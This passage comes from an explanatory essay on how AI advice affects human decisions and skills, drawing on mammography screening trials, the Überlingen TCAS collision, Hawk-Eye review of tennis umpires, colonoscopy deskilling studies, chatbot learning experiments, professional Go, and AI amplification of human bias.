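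The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, and it did so with far less work for radiologists. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a clear result.

It is harder to say whether the women were better off. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Researchers would need to follow the women for much longer to learn whether fewer of them die.

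MASAI also changed both who read each mammogram and what they saw on it. The results support the whole arrangement, but they don't show how often radiologists changed their minds because of a mark on the screen.

### Collision warnings

Pilots don't have time to weigh a collision warning the way a doctor weighs an alert. The system on most airliners, called TCAS, detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the units coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

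On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in Germany. A Swiss air-traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automated collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend, and its crew obeyed. The planes collided just below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

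If both crews had followed their warnings, the planes would have moved apart. If the Boeing's crew had ignored theirs and stayed level, they would have passed about 1,000 feet above the Tupolev. The planes collided because only one crew followed the system. With TCAS, compliance by one crew can therefore be worse than compliance by neither, whereas a clinician who follows half of AI Consult's advice may still achieve half of the benefit.

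Germany's accident investigation bureau found in its 2004 report that the Tupolev's crew had incomplete and partly contradictory rules on what to do when a controller's instruction conflicted with a collision warning. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the warning. This rule is useful partly because each crew can rely on the other to follow it too. It also makes sense because TCAS tracks the other aircraft from second to second, while the controller in 2002 didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew.

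A rule like this wouldn't suit sepsis alerts. Hart could see that his patient had failing kidneys, which the protocol didn't allow for. No other nurse's actions depended on Hart obeying the software, either.

### Tennis umpires

Since 2006, professional tennis players at top tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then determines whether the ball was in, and the umpire can't refuse the correction. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared umpires' calls before and after this review began.

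Tennis umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. They also called more balls in, so they wrongly stopped fewer rallies but more often let play continue after the ball had landed out. Having a wrong "out" call overturned is more embarrassing, because the call has already interrupted the point.

The researchers estimate that, under review, umpires minded wrong "out" calls about twice as much as before. An umpire who disliked wrong "out" and wrong "in" calls equally would call a ball out whenever she thought it more likely out than in. If a wrong "out" call now feels twice as bad to her, she should call a ball out only when she is at least two-thirds sure. She will then call doubtful balls differently, even though she sees them as well as before.

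The study compares two periods, so other changes in tennis could explain some of the difference. But the pattern is a useful warning for anyone who uses a machine to monitor people. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved, and a clinician can lower that number as easily by following a wrong alert as by following a right one.

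## Whether being corrected builds or erodes human skill

The fall in red alerts at Penda could mean that clinicians learned from the software's corrections, but nobody tested them without it. Their unaided ability matters even if the software is always available, because they have to notice its mistakes to correct them. If working with a machine erodes that ability, correction will go only from the machine to the person.

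### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation could erode operators' skills in industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail. Without practice, the operator's skills fade, so a former expert may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

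Knowledge fades too. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do this.

She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training because they give operators the least practice.

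The argument applies less directly to AI advice. An operator watching an automatic plant isn't controlling it, but a radiologist who examines every scan before looking at the software's answer is still practising reading scans. She may also learn when the software flags something she missed.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

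In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience.

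The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors this experienced are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like, so a change in attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge.

However, the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

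Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become worse at finding them and the software only partly made up for it. The examinations with AI don't show which explanation is right.

Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why detection fell most at those centres, but not why the average across all four fell. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

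### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
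| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between doctors, the researchers found no significant change in unaided detection in either group. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved mostly because the three with the lowest original rates did few examinations in the last phase. Even if every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would have risen to about 35.8%.

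For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients. The comparable Polish figure was 0.70, so the Norwegian result is consistent with a modest lasting decline, but probably not one that large. But AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

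Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, makes this explanation less convincing. It followed a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Like the Polish doctors, its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, but their detection rates without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high rates even seemed to improve.

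Over three years, though, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also points out that the team included developers of the software. (It describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.) In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team acknowledges that its patient groups may have differed in ways it didn't measure, and says the studies of deskilling vary too much to allow firm conclusions. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided work, but it is weak evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

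These studies provide little evidence about Bainbridge's next generation, who will learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025). In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers think AI's frequent alerts taught the first group to inspect the bowel more carefully.

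But the doctors were not randomly assigned to training, and each group had only three doctors. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, detection rates before AI ranged from 22% to 46%, so a five-point gap could easily be due to which doctors were in each group.

Patients may benefit from AI even if doctors' unaided skill declines, as long as doctors keep using the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

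### Practising with a chatbot

Students are a better test of whether AI prevents people from acquiring a skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without it, than students who had practised without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). The version that gave hints largely avoided this loss, as *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

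The hint-giving version raised practice scores even more, by 127%, yet its users did no better on the exam than students without AI. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. Bastani and colleagues had also given this version teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, so it was probably more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

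Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people AI help with a series of problems and then removed it. In a reading experiment with 168 people, those who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three problems than those who had never had it, and skipped more of them. One session is too short for people to lose the ability to read, so much of this effect was probably reluctance to go back to working without help.

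*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes three other experiments, one each by Shen and Tamkin, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes. In the first, software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. The table compares people who had used AI with people who hadn't, when neither group could use it.

| Experiment | Unaided test | Result for people who had used AI |
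|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted chatbot | Later exam | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Later exam | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Last three problems | 76% solved, compared with 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Later quiz | 17% lower |
| Barcaui | Surprise test after 45 days | 11 percentage points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Supervised test | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

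Unlike most of the other studies, Contractor and Reyes found that skill improved, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most. People who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

AI can also help people do a task without teaching them about it. *Verification Learning Theory* describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. Afterwards, they knew no more about the subject than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

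### Professional Go players

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professional players soon had superhuman programs to learn from. They can study with these programs between tournaments but must play tournament games without them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen. A smaller reduction meant a better decision. For example, if the program's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the reduction was three percentage points.

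Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves, those absent from earlier recorded play, also became more common and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Some of the improvement may come from memory, since a player who memorises a program's usual opening will score well by this measure without necessarily understanding it. The study also compares different periods, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed. Still, players made these decisions without help, so the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from a stronger machine must erode skill.

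### Absorbing a system's errors

People can learn a machine's mistakes as well as its strengths. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people to judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an AI system on these answers, and it chose "sad" about 65% of the time.

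A system can amplify a bias in its training data simply by learning to match that data. Suppose that people label 53 of 100 ambiguous pictures "sad", and the system can't tell which ones. If it randomly labels 53% of them "sad", it will match people's labels on about 50 pictures. If it labels all of them "sad", it will match on 53, so the more biased policy scores better.

Glickman and Sharot then had new participants judge the faces, see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. Over time, these people also became more likely to choose "sad", even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. Bias grew significantly more in these experiments than when people interacted with other people, and participants often underestimated the AI's influence on them. In a different task, working with an accurate system made people more accurate, so people can learn good judgment in the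 same way.

The faces were ambiguous and the sessions short, so the effect may be weaker where people have firm knowledge or learn the right answer. But if it occurs at work, standard measures of reliance will not detect it, because a person who has absorbed the machine's bias agrees with its wrong answer from the start. The team also loses a chance to correct the error, because the person, who would otherwise have got the case right, now makes the same mistake as the machine.

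### What separates learning from erosion

People seem to learn more when they attempt a problem before getting the answer, and designers also use this order to reduce over-reliance. Go players choose every tournament move before a program evaluates it. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But those people chose how to use the AI, and they may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

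*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers better evidence because it compared experimental conditions. Some participants received metacognitive feedback (feedback on their own thinking) while they learned with an AI assistant. They gave the assistant fewer problems and later scored higher without it. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either outcome. Access to the assistant alone didn't significantly lower unaided scores, so the harm Bastani and colleagues found isn't inevitable.

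A correction also teaches more if the person can work out the reason for it. *Verification Learning Theory* gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial was on trained athletes. A person who accepts an AI's verdict that the evidence is inadequate will be right about this drink, but to judge the next claim alone, they must have learned to check whether the people in the trial resemble the people the claim is about.

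The AI doesn't always have to put the reason into words. A Go program mostly shows winning chances and likely continuations, but a professional can play the continuations out and discover why a move fails. A beginner might learn very little from the same display. This difference in skill may be why the Japanese doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved while the others didn't, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

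People's results with AI don't show which kind of learning has taken place. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with an assistant in a board game tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). This may be because weaker players relied on the assistant more, but an employer who judged players by their assisted scores would still have tended to pick those who did worse alone.

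Tests of how people perform without AI also need careful design. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which 289 medical students practised diagnosis with different kinds of AI support and then worked alone. In every case that tested a hidden diagnostic rule, the correct answer was "positive", so a student could score well either by learning the rule or by just saying "positive" more often.

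Hospitals would also struggle to detect deskilling from routine results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before introducing AI and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 76 each over both periods combined. A hospital could pool its doctors' results, but testing a doctor on recorded examinations in which experts had already located the growths would be a better way to find out whether her own skill had declined.
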